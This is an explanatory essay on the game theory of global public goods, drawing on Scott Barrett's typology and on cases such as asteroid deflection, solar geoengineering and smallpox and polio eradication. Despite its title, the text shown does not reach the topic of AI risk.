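# Why states cooperate on global public goods, and what that implies for cooperation on AI risk

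## Public goods between states and the temptation to free ride

A global public good is a good whose benefits reach people in all or nearly all countries, whether or not their governments helped to provide it. Examples include a stable climate, an intact ozone layer and a world without smallpox. States have supplied some of these goods in abundance and others hardly at all. The economist Scott Barrett attributes this largely to differences in how the goods are provided. One capable state can provide some of them alone, while others require every state to take part, and this affects a state's reasons for contributing. His argument combines public economics, the study of taxes and government spending, with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

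### Public, private, club and common

Economists classify goods by two tests: whether one party's use leaves less for others, and whether anyone can keep others from using the good.

A private good depletes with use, and its owner can withhold it. Crude oil on the world market is an example, since a burned barrel is gone and a seller can refuse to sell. A club good does not deplete with use, but its owner can still withhold it. The encrypted military signal of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, can serve any number of receivers at once, but only forces authorised by the US government can read it. A common resource depletes with use, and nobody may keep others away from it. Fish on the high seas are an example, since every catch leaves fewer fish and any state may send boats.

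Using a public good does not deplete it, and nobody can exclude others from it. The ozone layer protects Norway without protecting Chile any less, and no state could withdraw that protection from a neighbour that refused to contribute. Barrett, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of a meteor shower. One person can watch it without diminishing anyone else's view, and if the town dims its lights, everyone watching sees it better.

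These two features make public goods hard to provide. A party that receives the same benefit whether or not it contributes has a reason to let others contribute. Free riding means enjoying a good that others provide while contributing little or nothing. Common resources have a similar problem. According to the economist Zetland, the difference is that free riding occurs in the provision of public goods but in the consumption of common resources. Barrett thinks that, between states, the similarity matters more than the difference. A licence system could in principle close a fishery to outsiders, but international law does not permit this on the high seas.

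Pure public goods are rare. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Anomaly (2009) counts clean air and the eradication of a disease among the purest. He adds that impure public goods usually have the same problem, because many parties with different aims and budgets each have an incentive to let someone else pay.

### What a government can do and the world cannot

Free riding is a problem inside countries too. National defence is a public good for a country's citizens, and voluntary payment would not sustain it. So the state taxes its citizens, in some countries conscripts them, and prosecutes those who evade either duty. It also orders factories to cut their pollution, usually without compensating them. Barrett even describes the state as an institution for overcoming free riding.

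No body has such powers over states. The United Nations cannot levy a tax; its members owe it contributions, but membership is voluntary. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Regulations adopted by the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) bind members by default, but a member can opt out by explicitly rejecting them. The duties that states accept may also be narrow. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in China, the authorities kept the outbreak secret, and the disease reached other continents within weeks. China had no legal obligation to report the outbreak, because the WHO regulations then in force covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

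International law has a norm that states should keep the agreements they enter, but no norm that they should enter agreements in the first place. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, builds on this distinction between compliance (doing what a treaty requires after joining) and participation (joining at all). He also warns against applying results from other settings to states. Companies can enforce a contract in court, and fishermen who manage their own inshore waters do so under a national government that could intervene. States have no comparable authority above them, so any agreement between them has to be one that each prefers to keep.

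*Collective Action in an Asymmetric World* (Chen and Zeckhauser, 2016), which looks at climate change, concludes that a central authority able to tax and spend can readily provide the efficient amount of a public good, and that voluntary arrangements without one will fall well short. Barrett is not persuaded that the world therefore needs such an authority. Peoples want different things, so a world government would have to favour some over others, and few states show interest in handing over their powers. Even the European Union grew by voluntary steps, and its members kept the right to leave.

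### Ten countries and one payment

Suppose ten identical countries each choose once whether to pay 1 or nothing toward a public good. Each payment gives every country, including the payer, a benefit worth 0.3.

If no country contributes, each gets 0. If all ten contribute, each receives ten benefits of 0.3, or 3 in total, and ends with 2 after subtracting its own contribution of 1. If one country abstains while the other nine contribute, it receives nine benefits of 0.3 and subtracts nothing, so it ends with 2.7, while the other nine end with 1.7 each. The abstainer is free riding, and it does better than it would if every country contributed.

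Each country is tempted to free ride whatever the others do. A country that pays spends 1 and gets 0.3 back, so it ends up 0.7 worse off than if it had abstained, whether none or all nine of the others pay. Abstaining is therefore what game theorists call a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for nobody to pay, which leaves every country with 0, although each would get 2 if all ten paid.

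This is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each shortens his own sentence by confessing, but both serve less time if both stay silent than if both confess.

Barrett's 1998 paper contains the general form. Let *z* be the number of countries that pay. A country that abstains gets *bz*, and a country that pays gets *dz* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of paying and *b* and *d* are the benefits that each payment brings to an abstainer and to a payer. In the ten-country example *b* and *d* are both 0.3 and *c* is 1. (Barrett lets *d* exceed *b*, to cover goods worth more to states that contribute themselves.) When *b* and *d* are equal and *N* countries share the good, the dilemma exists whenever

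*b* < *c* < *Nb*,

which for the example means that 1 lies between 0.3 and 3. Each half of the condition matters. Were the benefit to each country 1.2, every country would pay for its own sake and there would be no problem to solve. Were it 0.08, a payment of 1 would create only 0.8 for the whole world, and the countries would be right to keep their money. A public good is in short supply only by comparison with the amount that would make the total payoff to the world as large as possible, and for some goods that amount is zero.

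The problem arises even if all ten governments know every number in the example and bear each other no ill will. They can meet and promise to pay, but an unenforced promise does not change the loss of 0.7. Barrett (1999) writes in *International Cooperation* that if the game is played once, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good." A treaty between countries that interact repeatedly can change the payoffs, but only for a limited number of members.

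### When the same payment makes a different game

The dilemma depended on the numbers and on the assumption that the benefits of separate payments add up. Suppose instead that the good is provided only if all ten countries pay, and is then worth 3 to each, with everything else unchanged. If the other nine pay, a country gains 2 by paying and 0 by not paying, so it pays. If it expects even one other country not to pay, it withholds its own payment, because it would lose 1 and get nothing. The game has two equilibria, one in which all pay and one in which none do, and every country prefers the first. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate only if confident that the others will. The countries don't need the threat of punishment to cooperate, but they may lack confidence in each other.

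An assurance game is one form of coordination, in which each state wants to do what the others do. In other forms, it matters little which choice the states make as long as they all make the same one. Neighbouring countries rarely drive on different sides of the road, for example. Gibraltar changed sides in 1929 to reduce accidents in its traffic with Spain, and Sweden changed in 1967 for the same reason. No agreement compelled either of them to change. Air travel needs more organisation. Pilots and controllers need a common language, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, makes the rules that guarantee one. Once such a rule exists, airlines want to follow it. States can also get stuck with a poor standard because no state gains by abandoning it on its own, which is one reason international bodies help choose standards.

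Suppose, finally, that a single payment of 1 gives every country the full benefit of 3, and that further payments add nothing. A country that expects no one else to pay does best to pay, getting 2 instead of 0. If it expects another country to pay, it does best not to, getting 3 instead of 2. With ten countries, there are ten equilibria, each with exactly one payer, and every country would prefer that another country paid. Game theorists call this game chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The danger is that every country waits for another to pay and none does. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) analyses a two-country version in which, if neither country has any reason to defer to the other, each contributes with a probability of one half, so in a quarter of cases neither contributes.

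The table shows one country's payoffs in the three versions of the example. In each cell, the first number is its payoff if it pays, and the second is its payoff if it does not.

| Version of the example | No other country pays | One other pays | All nine others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits add up (prisoners' dilemma) | −0.7 / 0 | −0.4 / 0.3 | 2 / 2.7 |
| All ten must pay (assurance game) | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
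| One payment is enough (chicken) | 2 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 |

### Where the theory comes from

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the idea of a public good its modern form in a 1954 paper about what governments should spend money on. He wrote of "collective consumption goods", which one person can enjoy without taking anything from another. According to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2009), Samuelson's paper met strong criticism but led to a large body of research.

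Samuelson was writing with a government in mind, while Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, asked what groups do without compulsion. Olson rejected many social scientists' assumption that people with a common interest will act on it much as a single person acts on a personal interest. He argued that rational members of a large group will not contribute to a common goal, even one they all agree on, unless someone coerces them or offers each contributor a separate reward. Members of a small group may well provide some of the good voluntarily, though usually less than the best amount for the group.

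Size matters because a larger decision-maker takes into account more of a public good's benefits. Suppose the ten countries in the example formed two blocs of five, each deciding for all its members. Each payment would bring the bloc that made it five benefits of 0.3, or 1.5, for a cost of 1. Both blocs would therefore make every payment they could, and every country would end with 2, even though the good itself had not changed. Olson also observed a "surprising tendency" for the small members of a group to exploit the large ones. If one of the ten countries valued each payment at 1.2 while the rest still valued it at 0.3, that country would pay regardless of what the others did, and the other nine would benefit without paying.

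Olson's argument dealt mostly with the size and make-up of the group. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked how separate contributions combine to produce the good. Samuelson's successors had usually added them up, and Hirshleifer proposed two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. His example was a circular island protected by a dike, where each owner builds one stretch and the lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines the amount, as when several laboratories look for the same discovery and one success serves all. In symbols, if country *i* contributes *x*ᵢ, the supply of the good is the sum of the *x*ᵢ, the smallest of them, or the largest. These three rules generalize the three versions of the ten-country game.

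The rule affects how people behave in practice as well as in theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot, and their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed this. They also noted that people free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts, and offered the variety of rules as one explanation. Their subjects were individuals, not governments, so the result supports the logic more than it supports any forecast about states. Widespread free riding also doesn't always prevent the good from being provided. In the chicken version of the example, nine of the ten countries free ride, and all ten still get the good.

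Arce and Sandler doubt that public goods between states often depend only on the smallest contribution or only on the largest. The second-best effort usually counts for something. For example, two polio vaccines were developed separately, and both proved useful. Arce and Sandler therefore prefer the terms "weaker-link" and "better-shot" for goods where the smallest or the largest contribution matters most but the others still count.

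### Barrett's five kinds

Barrett (2007) combined these ideas in *Why Cooperate?*, a book about the incentives of states. He kept Hirshleifer's three rules under the names aggregate effort, weakest link and single best effort, and added two kinds, mutual restraint and coordination. The table below condenses Barrett's table from the 2010 edition. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on artificial intelligence, reprints the original table in full.

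| Kind | Supply depends on | Examples | Do states need to share the cost? | Is enforcement hard? | Institutions that serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one state or by a group acting together | Asteroid defence, knowledge, peacekeeping | Yes, when states provide the good collectively | Not normally | Treaties in some cases; in others, international organisations such as the UN |
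| Weakest link | The weakest effort by any state | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | In some cases | Yes, except where coordination is enough | Consensus in the World Health Assembly (the WHO's governing body), Security Council resolutions, customary law |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all states | Climate change mitigation, ozone layer protection | Yes, with industrialised countries helping developing ones | Yes | Treaties |
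| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | No | Yes | Treaties, norms, customary law |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for time, oil tankers and cars | No | No, though enough states must take part | Non-binding resolutions; treaties in some cases |

Barrett's central claim is that different kinds of global public goods face different obstacles to supply and so need different remedies. The columns on cost and enforcement support this, because a good often presents one difficulty without the other. Refraining from nuclear tests requires no budget, but each state has to be confident that its rivals are refraining too. Asteroid defence may need a lot of joint funding but little enforcement once the states that want it have agreed on who pays. Only aggregate effort has an unqualified yes in both columns. An institution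 that works for one kind of good may therefore be useless for another. A treaty can help to cut greenhouse gases, because the efforts of many states add up even if some stay outside. But Barrett argues that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for eradicating a disease, because eradication needs every country to take part and a treaty binds only those that choose to join.

In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett says that supply depends on the kind of good, how many countries share it, how unequal their costs and benefits are, and how the institutions are designed. Governments can do little to change the good or which countries share it, but they can choose the institutions, so Barrett gives those most of his attention.

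The five kinds of good in the table can overlap, because three of them describe how contributions combine, while mutual restraint and coordination describe what states have to do or what they want. Barrett's own 2006 chapter treats the ozone layer first as a matter of total effort and later as a case where countries gain by mutual restraint. States can also face different games over the same kind of good. Disease eradication is always a weakest-link good, but which game states face depends on the costs and benefits for the last country that still has the disease. If that country gains by eliminating it, states need only coordinate; if it does not, they face a prisoners' dilemma.

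The other difficulty is deciding which goods belong in the table. Barrett's list of mutual-restraint goods includes bans on biotechnology research, and elsewhere in the book he extends the idea to human rights and bans on therapeutic cloning. Anomaly objects that this stretches it too far. If a massacre harms outsiders because they know about it, he points out, then covering it up would also be a public good, and perhaps a cheaper one. He also doubts that most people in the world have an informed opinion on cloning. The framework appeals to him because some outcomes are good for everyone whatever their moral commitments, and a ban that many would reject is not such an outcome. A government that stays out of a ban because it wants the research to go ahead is not free riding, and changing the incentives to participate or defect would not resolve its disagreement with the others.

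## Goods that one state can supply for everyone

Some global public goods require only a single best effort, meaning that one state or group of states can supply them for everyone. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed their polio vaccines in the United States with money from the March of Dimes, a private American organisation, and people worldwide have used them since. Anomaly counts satellite navigation as another example. The United States built GPS for its own purposes, and anyone with a receiver can use the open signal.

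### When one state will pay

Suppose a project costs 10 and would bring one state a benefit of 12. That state gains 2 by paying for the whole project, even if no other state contributes. Barrett (2008), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, writes this condition as

*B*₁ > *C*,

where *C* is the cost of the project and *B*₁ is the benefit to the state that gains most from it. The state that gains most need not be the one that pays. If a second state would get 11, it too would rather pay than go without, and the first would happily let it. The condition makes it very likely that some state will pay, but it leaves open which one.

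Now suppose that the project still costs 10 but is worth only 5, 4 and 3 to the three states that want it. None of them will pay for it alone, and no two of them gain enough together. All three together gain 12. If they split the cost in proportion to their benefits, they pay about 4.2, 3.3 and 2.5, and each comes out ahead. In general, a group of *k* states can gain by paying whenever

*B*₁ + … + *B*ₖ > *C*.

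This case has two outcomes that no state can improve on by itself: all three pay, or none does. As in the assurance game, each will pay its share if it is confident that the other two will pay theirs. They also have to agree on the shares. Many splits would leave all three better off, so each has a reason to hold out for a smaller share.

States have often managed to share the cost of such goods. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which its members set up under a 1953 treaty, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Probably neither project would have been worth its full cost to any one country.

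### Deflecting an asteroid

*Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary published by the research institute Resources for the Future, illustrates the single best effort with a hypothetical asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. Engineers know several ways to change its orbit. A rich state would lose everything in the collision, so *B*₁ exceeds any cost it could bear. It would pay for the deflection by itself if it had to, and the only real constraint would be whether the technology worked.

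There is some evidence that deflecting an asteroid would work. In 2022 NASA, the American space agency, crashed a spacecraft called DART into an asteroid to alter its course. According to *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid* (Torbet, 2026), even a relatively small push like this could deflect a very large asteroid if the push came early enough.

The warning system then had its first real use with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered in December 2024. Early calculations gave the asteroid a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. On 27 January 2025 the estimated chance passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations' space office, under a procedure more than ten years old, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed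 the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Passing 1% also called for notices to other US agencies and to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, according to a NASA statement in OKDIARIO's *La NASA, obligada a activar la defensa planetaria*.

The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at about 3%. By the end of February 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA) had cut it to 0.001%, according to Fakti.bg's *Астрономи следят най-опасния астероид, заплашвал Земята и Луната със сблъсък*. A 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon remained for another year. In February 2026 astronomers found it again with the James Webb Space Telescope, in observations that European and American teams planned together. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that it will pass the Moon at a distance of more than 20,000 kilometres.

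The episode showed that agencies can share observations and issue a warning quickly. It didn't test whether any state would pay for a deflection, because the danger disappeared before anyone had to decide. The asteroid was also much smaller than the one in the thought experiment. An object about 60 metres wide could devastate a region but would not threaten humanity, so most of the benefit of deflecting it would go to the countries in its path. If one of those countries were the United States, the condition for acting alone would probably hold. If they were all poor countries without rockets, they would have to rely on states with less to gain to launch the mission.

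A state that tried to deflect an asteroid to protect its own territory could also endanger a country that had been safe. Hitting an asteroid changes its speed slightly, so it crosses the Earth's orbit a little earlier or later. If the push is too weak, the asteroid may still hit the Earth, but in a different place. The newly endangered country would want a say in the decision to launch, and perhaps a promise of compensation. The planning group can advise space agencies but cannot order or forbid a launch, so by default the decision is left to the state that can launch the mission.

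### Why such goods can still run short

Anomaly expects single best efforts to be in short supply even when several states would each gain by paying, because each government would rather leave the cost to another that can afford it. The version of the ten-country game in which one payment is enough shows how serious this can be. Suppose no country stands out as the one that should pay, so each pays with the same probability. A country that pays gets 2, while one that abstains gets 3 if at least one other country pays and nothing otherwise. Countries will randomize between paying and abstaining only if both give the same average payoff, which requires the chance that all the others abstain to be one third.

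The good becomes less likely to be supplied as more countries are able to supply it. If only two countries can, each abstains with a probability of one third, and the chance that neither supplies it is one in nine. With ten countries, each abstains about 89% of the time, and the chance that none supplies it rises to about 30%. The good is more likely to be supplied when everyone knows that one country has far more at stake than the rest, because the others expect that country to act and it gains little by waiting for them.

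A state that is willing to supply a good may still supply too little of it, because it considers only its own benefit. Suppose a rich state has paid for a telescope survey that finds most of the dangerous asteroids. A better survey would cost 3 units more, and would bring 2 units of extra benefit to that state and 4 to other countries. The state will not pay for the improvement, although the world would gain 6 units for a cost of 3.

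The United States stood to gain enough from a polio vaccine to justify paying for it alone, but no rich country stands to gain as much from a vaccine for a disease confined to the tropics. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods quotes an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. Poor countries do benefit from research that rich countries carry out for themselves. One study Barrett cites found that this research may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion in a year, almost half of what they received in official aid. But poor countries don't choose what the research is about.

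### Sharing the bill

Other countries can make a single best effort more likely by paying part of its cost. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 7 to the only state able to carry it out. The state will not fund the project alone, but it will go ahead if others contribute 4, because its share falls to 6.

Barrett treats the 1991 Gulf War as a case of this kind. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary means" to remove it, and a coalition led by the United States did so. Barrett argues that almost every country benefited, because the war upheld the rule against annexing a neighbour, removed a threat to the region and steadied the oil market. Almost every country gave political support, and many also gave money or equipment, but the United States did not need every country that benefited to fight.

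Voluntary payments have to be collected each time, and a contributor may fear paying while others don't. The UN partly avoids these problems by fixing members' shares in advance. Each member owes a percentage of the regular budget based on its size and wealth. For peacekeeping, the five permanent members of the Security Council pay about 22% more than their regular share, and developing countries pay less. Each permanent member can veto a mission, so the members with the most control also pay the most relative to their regular shares. They still pay only part of the cost of the missions they approve, which encourages them to approve more.

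But the UN has little power to make members pay. In 2000 the United States' required share was 25% of the regular budget and just over 30% of peacekeeping costs. Congress had decided in 1995 to pay no more than 25% of peacekeeping costs, and by June 2000 the country was $900 million behind, about 70% of all peacekeeping arrears. Ukraine came next, at $190 million. Barrett concludes that the United States withheld the money to bargain for a lower share, and that this worked. Late in 2000 the General Assembly agreed to cut the US share of the regular budget to 22%, which lowered the US share of peacekeeping costs to just over 28% in 2001.

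A UN member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, and in May 1999 thirty states had lost theirs. A permanent member of the Security Council keeps its veto there even if it loses its Assembly vote, so the penalty is weakest for the largest payers. Some economists want wealthier developing countries to pay more. Barrett replies that those countries would probably demand more influence over which missions go ahead, and that nobody can be sure whether the result would be more peacekeeping or less.

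### When one state supplies too much

The danger so far has been that nobody pays, but when a project is very cheap and states disagree about whether they want it, one state may pay for it despite the others' objections. The main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight. Volcanoes already do this. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines lowered the Earth's surface temperature by about 0.5°C the following year.

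Cutting greenhouse gas emissions takes the combined effort of many states, whereas one state could use geoengineering to shade the whole planet. Barrett cites estimates that this would cost $8 billion a year, or $1 billion with specially engineered particles. He also cites an estimate that climate change would cost the United States about $2.5 billion a year. The United States would therefore gain by acting alone at $1 billion, but at $8 billion it would need partners, unless it feared abrupt or catastrophic warming, which would make the benefit much larger. Barrett thinks that some country or small group may well try geoengineering eventually, and that the hard question is who should decide.

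These estimates cover the cost of putting up the particles but not the harm they might do to other countries. The particles could damage the ozone layer and change regional weather, and they would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans. Many scientists also worried that even discussing geoengineering would weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. Barrett accepts that geoengineering and emissions cuts are substitutes, but he thinks the incentives to cut emissions were too weak before anyone took geoengineering seriously.

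The climatologist Michael MacCracken doubted that a coalition would keep paying for decades for spraying that had no visible benefit. Barrett answers that temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying stopped, so any country that had reason to start would have at least as much reason to continue. This makes the coalition more stable, but a war or an economic collapse that interrupted the spraying could cause sudden warming.

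Economists have disagreed about whether the benefits of geoengineering justify the risks. In *Reexamining the economics of aerosol geoengineering*, Bickel and Agrawal challenged a less favourable analysis. They found that geoengineering could pass a cost-benefit test in almost all of that analysis's scenarios once they changed the assumptions about how countries would use it. Harding and Moreno-Cruz (2016), in the subtitle of *Solar geoengineering*, describe economists' views as having gone "from incredible to inevitable and half-way back".

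Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls oversupply the "free-driver" problem, in contrast to free riding. In his model, geoengineering costs nothing to supply, each state has a preferred amount, and no state can undo what another has done. Suppose five states with equal populations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. The state that wants 10 keeps adding units until the total reaches 10, so the other four get more than they want.

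Weitzman proposes that states vote on the amount of geoengineering. He assumes that too much is worse than too little, and suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, that each excess unit does three times as much harm as each missing unit. He then proves that the best rule is to require three quarters of the votes to raise the amount and one quarter to lower it. In the example, four of the five states vote to go from 0 to 1, so the amount rises. It stays at 1 because only three would vote to go to 2 and only one would vote to return to 0. If each excess unit does 0.75 units of harm and each missing unit does 0.25, the total harm is 3.75 at 1, compared with 4 at 0 and 25.5 at 10.

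Weitzman himself calls the proposal naive. The proof assumes that every state suffers at the same rate from a unit too much or too little, and he admits that he cannot justify this. Real opponents might also threaten sanctions or force, or try to warm the planet back up, so the most eager state might not get its way even without a vote. A more basic difficulty is that the state wanting 10 units would have to obey a vote for 1. Weitzman gives his assembly an executive that could penalise disobedience, but he concedes that there are few precedents for binding international votes.

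Barrett looks instead at how states have made other decisions that put everyone at risk. When physicists planned the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, a few people worried that it might create a particle or a black hole that could destroy the Earth. CERN's safety study found no basis for any threat, and the countries paying for the machine decided to go ahead without consulting the rest of the world.

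The decision about whether to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus was more inclusive, although the two countries that held them, the United States and Russia, got what they wanted. In 1998 the WHO asked its 190 members for their views. Russia wanted to keep its samples, four countries including the United States were undecided, and the other 74 that replied favoured destruction. The United States then decided that it needed its stocks for research in case of a bioterrorist attack. As a compromise, the World Health Assembly reaffirmed the goal of destruction but allowed both countries to keep the virus for three more years, a period it later extended.

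Barrett wrote in 2008 that geoengineering was closer to the collider case, because no institution specified what countries could do. He proposed that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific advisory body, examine the option, and that the members of the UN climate convention then agree on when to allow it and how to share the cost. Sharing the cost would also give more countries a part in the decision. But a country determined to cool the planet could stay out of the agreement.

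## Goods limited by the state that does least

Disease eradication is a weakest-link good. A single state could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but no group of states can eradicate a disease that survives in a country outside the group. Botswana, for example, eliminated smallpox, but the disease came back from South Africa. Health officials wanted countries to act together to avoid "ping-pong smallpox", which *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* describes as countries repeatedly reinfecting one another.

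### Why one reservoir is enough

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproductive rate, *R*₀, the average number of people whom one infected person would infect in a population with no immunity. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune, that number falls to (1 − *p*)*R*₀. The disease dies out locally if the number stays below one, so the share of people a country has to immunise is about

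1 − 1/*R*₀.

Polio has an *R*₀ of about 6, so stopping its spread requires immunising about 83% of the population. Measles can be more than twice as contagious and may require more than 90%.

Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* applies this threshold to every country where the disease is endemic. The world eradicates the disease only if the lowest national vaccination rate reaches the threshold, so a country that vaccinates 99% of its people cannot make up for one that vaccinates 60%. Epidemiologists call it elimination when one country ends transmission within its borders, and eradication when every country does. Control means limiting transmission without ending it.

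Eradicating a disease, unlike controlling it, lets everyone stop vaccinating. This saves money, and with smallpox it also saved lives, because the vaccine killed a few of every million people who received it. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) shows that when eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication. Stopping just short of eradication is never best, because countries must then keep paying for a high vaccination rate indefinitely.

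### The eradication game

Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a paper by Barrett, contains a simple version of his smallpox model. A country that does not eliminate the disease gets a payoff of *β*. A country that eliminates it while it survives elsewhere gets *α*, which is less than *β*. If every country eliminates it, each gets *α* plus a dividend from eradication, *D*, and this total is more than *β*.

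Suppose there are ten countries, *β* is 5, *α* is 3 and *D* is 4. A country that eliminates the disease alone gets 3 instead of 5, because it has paid for elimination and must still vaccinate against imported cases. If the other nine have eliminated it, the tenth gets 7 by doing the same and 5 by not doing so. There are two equilibria, one in which all ten eliminate the disease and one in which none do. This is an assurance game, so each country will eliminate the disease if it is confident that the others will.

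Suppose that elimination costs one poor country more than it costs the rest, so that its *α* is 0. Even if all the others had eliminated the disease, it would get only 4 by doing the same and 5 by holding out. But the other nine would each gain 4 if it eliminated the disease, or 36 in total, so they could pay it slightly more than 1 and every country would be better off. They could also try to punish it for holding out, but that would be harder to organise because the WHO has no power to punish states. Punishment also would not help a government that doesn't know how to run the campaign.

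Without such a payment, coordination fails in this second example even though the world would gain from eradication. Barrett proves that this can happen even when all countries are identical. The last country counts only its own benefit from ending the disease, and it faces less risk by then because fewer infections arrive from abroad. *Eradication versus control* adds two easier cases. If eradication would cost the world more than it is worth, countries do best to control the disease instead. If each country gains from elimination whatever the others do, each will eliminate the disease without any agreement.

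The simple model doesn't quite fit the history of smallpox. The model has no equilibrium in which some countries eliminate a disease and others do not, yet rich countries had eliminated smallpox before the global campaign began. Elimination was worth it to them even while the disease survived abroad, but they could not stop vaccinating and collect the dividend until the poorest countries had eliminated smallpox too.

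### Smallpox

In 1958, the World Health Assembly announced a worldwide smallpox eradication programme, which the Soviet Union had proposed. Brazil, which had the most cases in the Americas, and many African countries at first declined to start vaccination programmes. In 1967, when smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people a year, the WHO obtained dedicated funds it could use to bring countries in. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) disputes the common view that the campaign gathered strength only in the mid-1960s. The last natural case occurred in 1977, independent experts certified eradication in December 1979, and the WHO ratified their finding in 1980.

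The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million. International donors gave $98 million and the countries where smallpox was endemic spent $200 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, which takes the figures from Barrett. He estimates the benefit to the world at about $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, a permanent saving of that size is worth $45 billion, which is about 450 times what the donors gave and about 150 times the total cost. An earlier paper of Barrett's gives a ratio of 90, which would still make eradication a very good investment.

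India shows why the poorest countries needed help more than pressure. Eliminating smallpox would cost India about $17 million extra and bring it benefits of about $150 million a year, mostly from avoided infections. India had tried to eliminate the disease on its own but lacked the technical and managerial expertise. Barrett says the same of many other poor countries. Foreign money and expertise still depended on local staff, and Bhattacharya (2008), in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, argues that field workers and communities in South Asia did much to determine how and when the campaign there ended.

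Paying for that help was itself a single-best-effort good, since one state could have done it alone. The United States would have gained even by paying the donors' whole share, because it saved about $150 million a year on vaccination, worth about $5 billion in the long run. Yet the WHO's members approved the first budget, of $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, by only two votes, and for the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Sweden and others eventually made up much of the shortfall.

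Barrett gives two explanations for governments' reluctance to pay for smallpox eradication. They may have hoped that someone else would pay, or thought it unfair to pay the whole bill for a benefit that everyone would share. The gains were also spread so thinly within each country that no group lobbied for the campaign. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett concludes that success was not inevitable, although his theory implies that free riding should not have been a problem.

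### Polio

In 2004 the campaign against polio expected to reach zero cases by about 2005. More than twenty years later, wild poliovirus is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Countries reported 99 wild polio cases in 2024, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025). VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) gives 52 for 2025, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan. By late October 2026 there had been 48 more, six in Pakistan and 42 in Afghanistan. Pakistan had reported nine by early November.

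The Afghan polio count for 2026 is uncertain. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026) reports that the WHO had confirmed 19 cases there by August, but the Afghan health ministry reportedly regarded some of the later ones as only suspected. Paralysis cases also understate how widely the virus circulates. By August, Pakistan had three cases but 118 positive environmental samples, twice as many samples as Afghanistan had.

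Afghanistan and Pakistan are weak links for different reasons. In September 2024 the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan, so vaccinators can work only at mosques and other fixed sites. Pakistan's government wants to eliminate polio, and in November 2026 it sent more than 200,000 workers door to door to reach 24 million children, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026). But some parents refuse the vaccine, false rumours circulate, and militants attack the teams. In September attackers in Balochistan killed two police officers guarding vaccinators. Barrett's game treats each country as one player with one payoff, so it leaves out the possibility that the weakest link is a district whose people distrust the government.

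The delay has been expensive. Barrett cites a 1998 estimate that the world would save $1.5 billion a year once it could stop vaccinating against polio. If those savings had begun in 2010, they would have totalled about $24 billion by the end of 2025. This rough figure leaves out the cost of two more decades of campaigns and the children polio has paralysed since.

Ending wild polio will not bring the savings immediately. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that occasionally spreads and regains its ability to paralyse. A country that kept using it would endanger children in countries that had stopped vaccinating, so countries also have to coordinate when to stop. The campaign aims to certify the end of wild polio by 2027 and of the main vaccine-derived strain by 2029.

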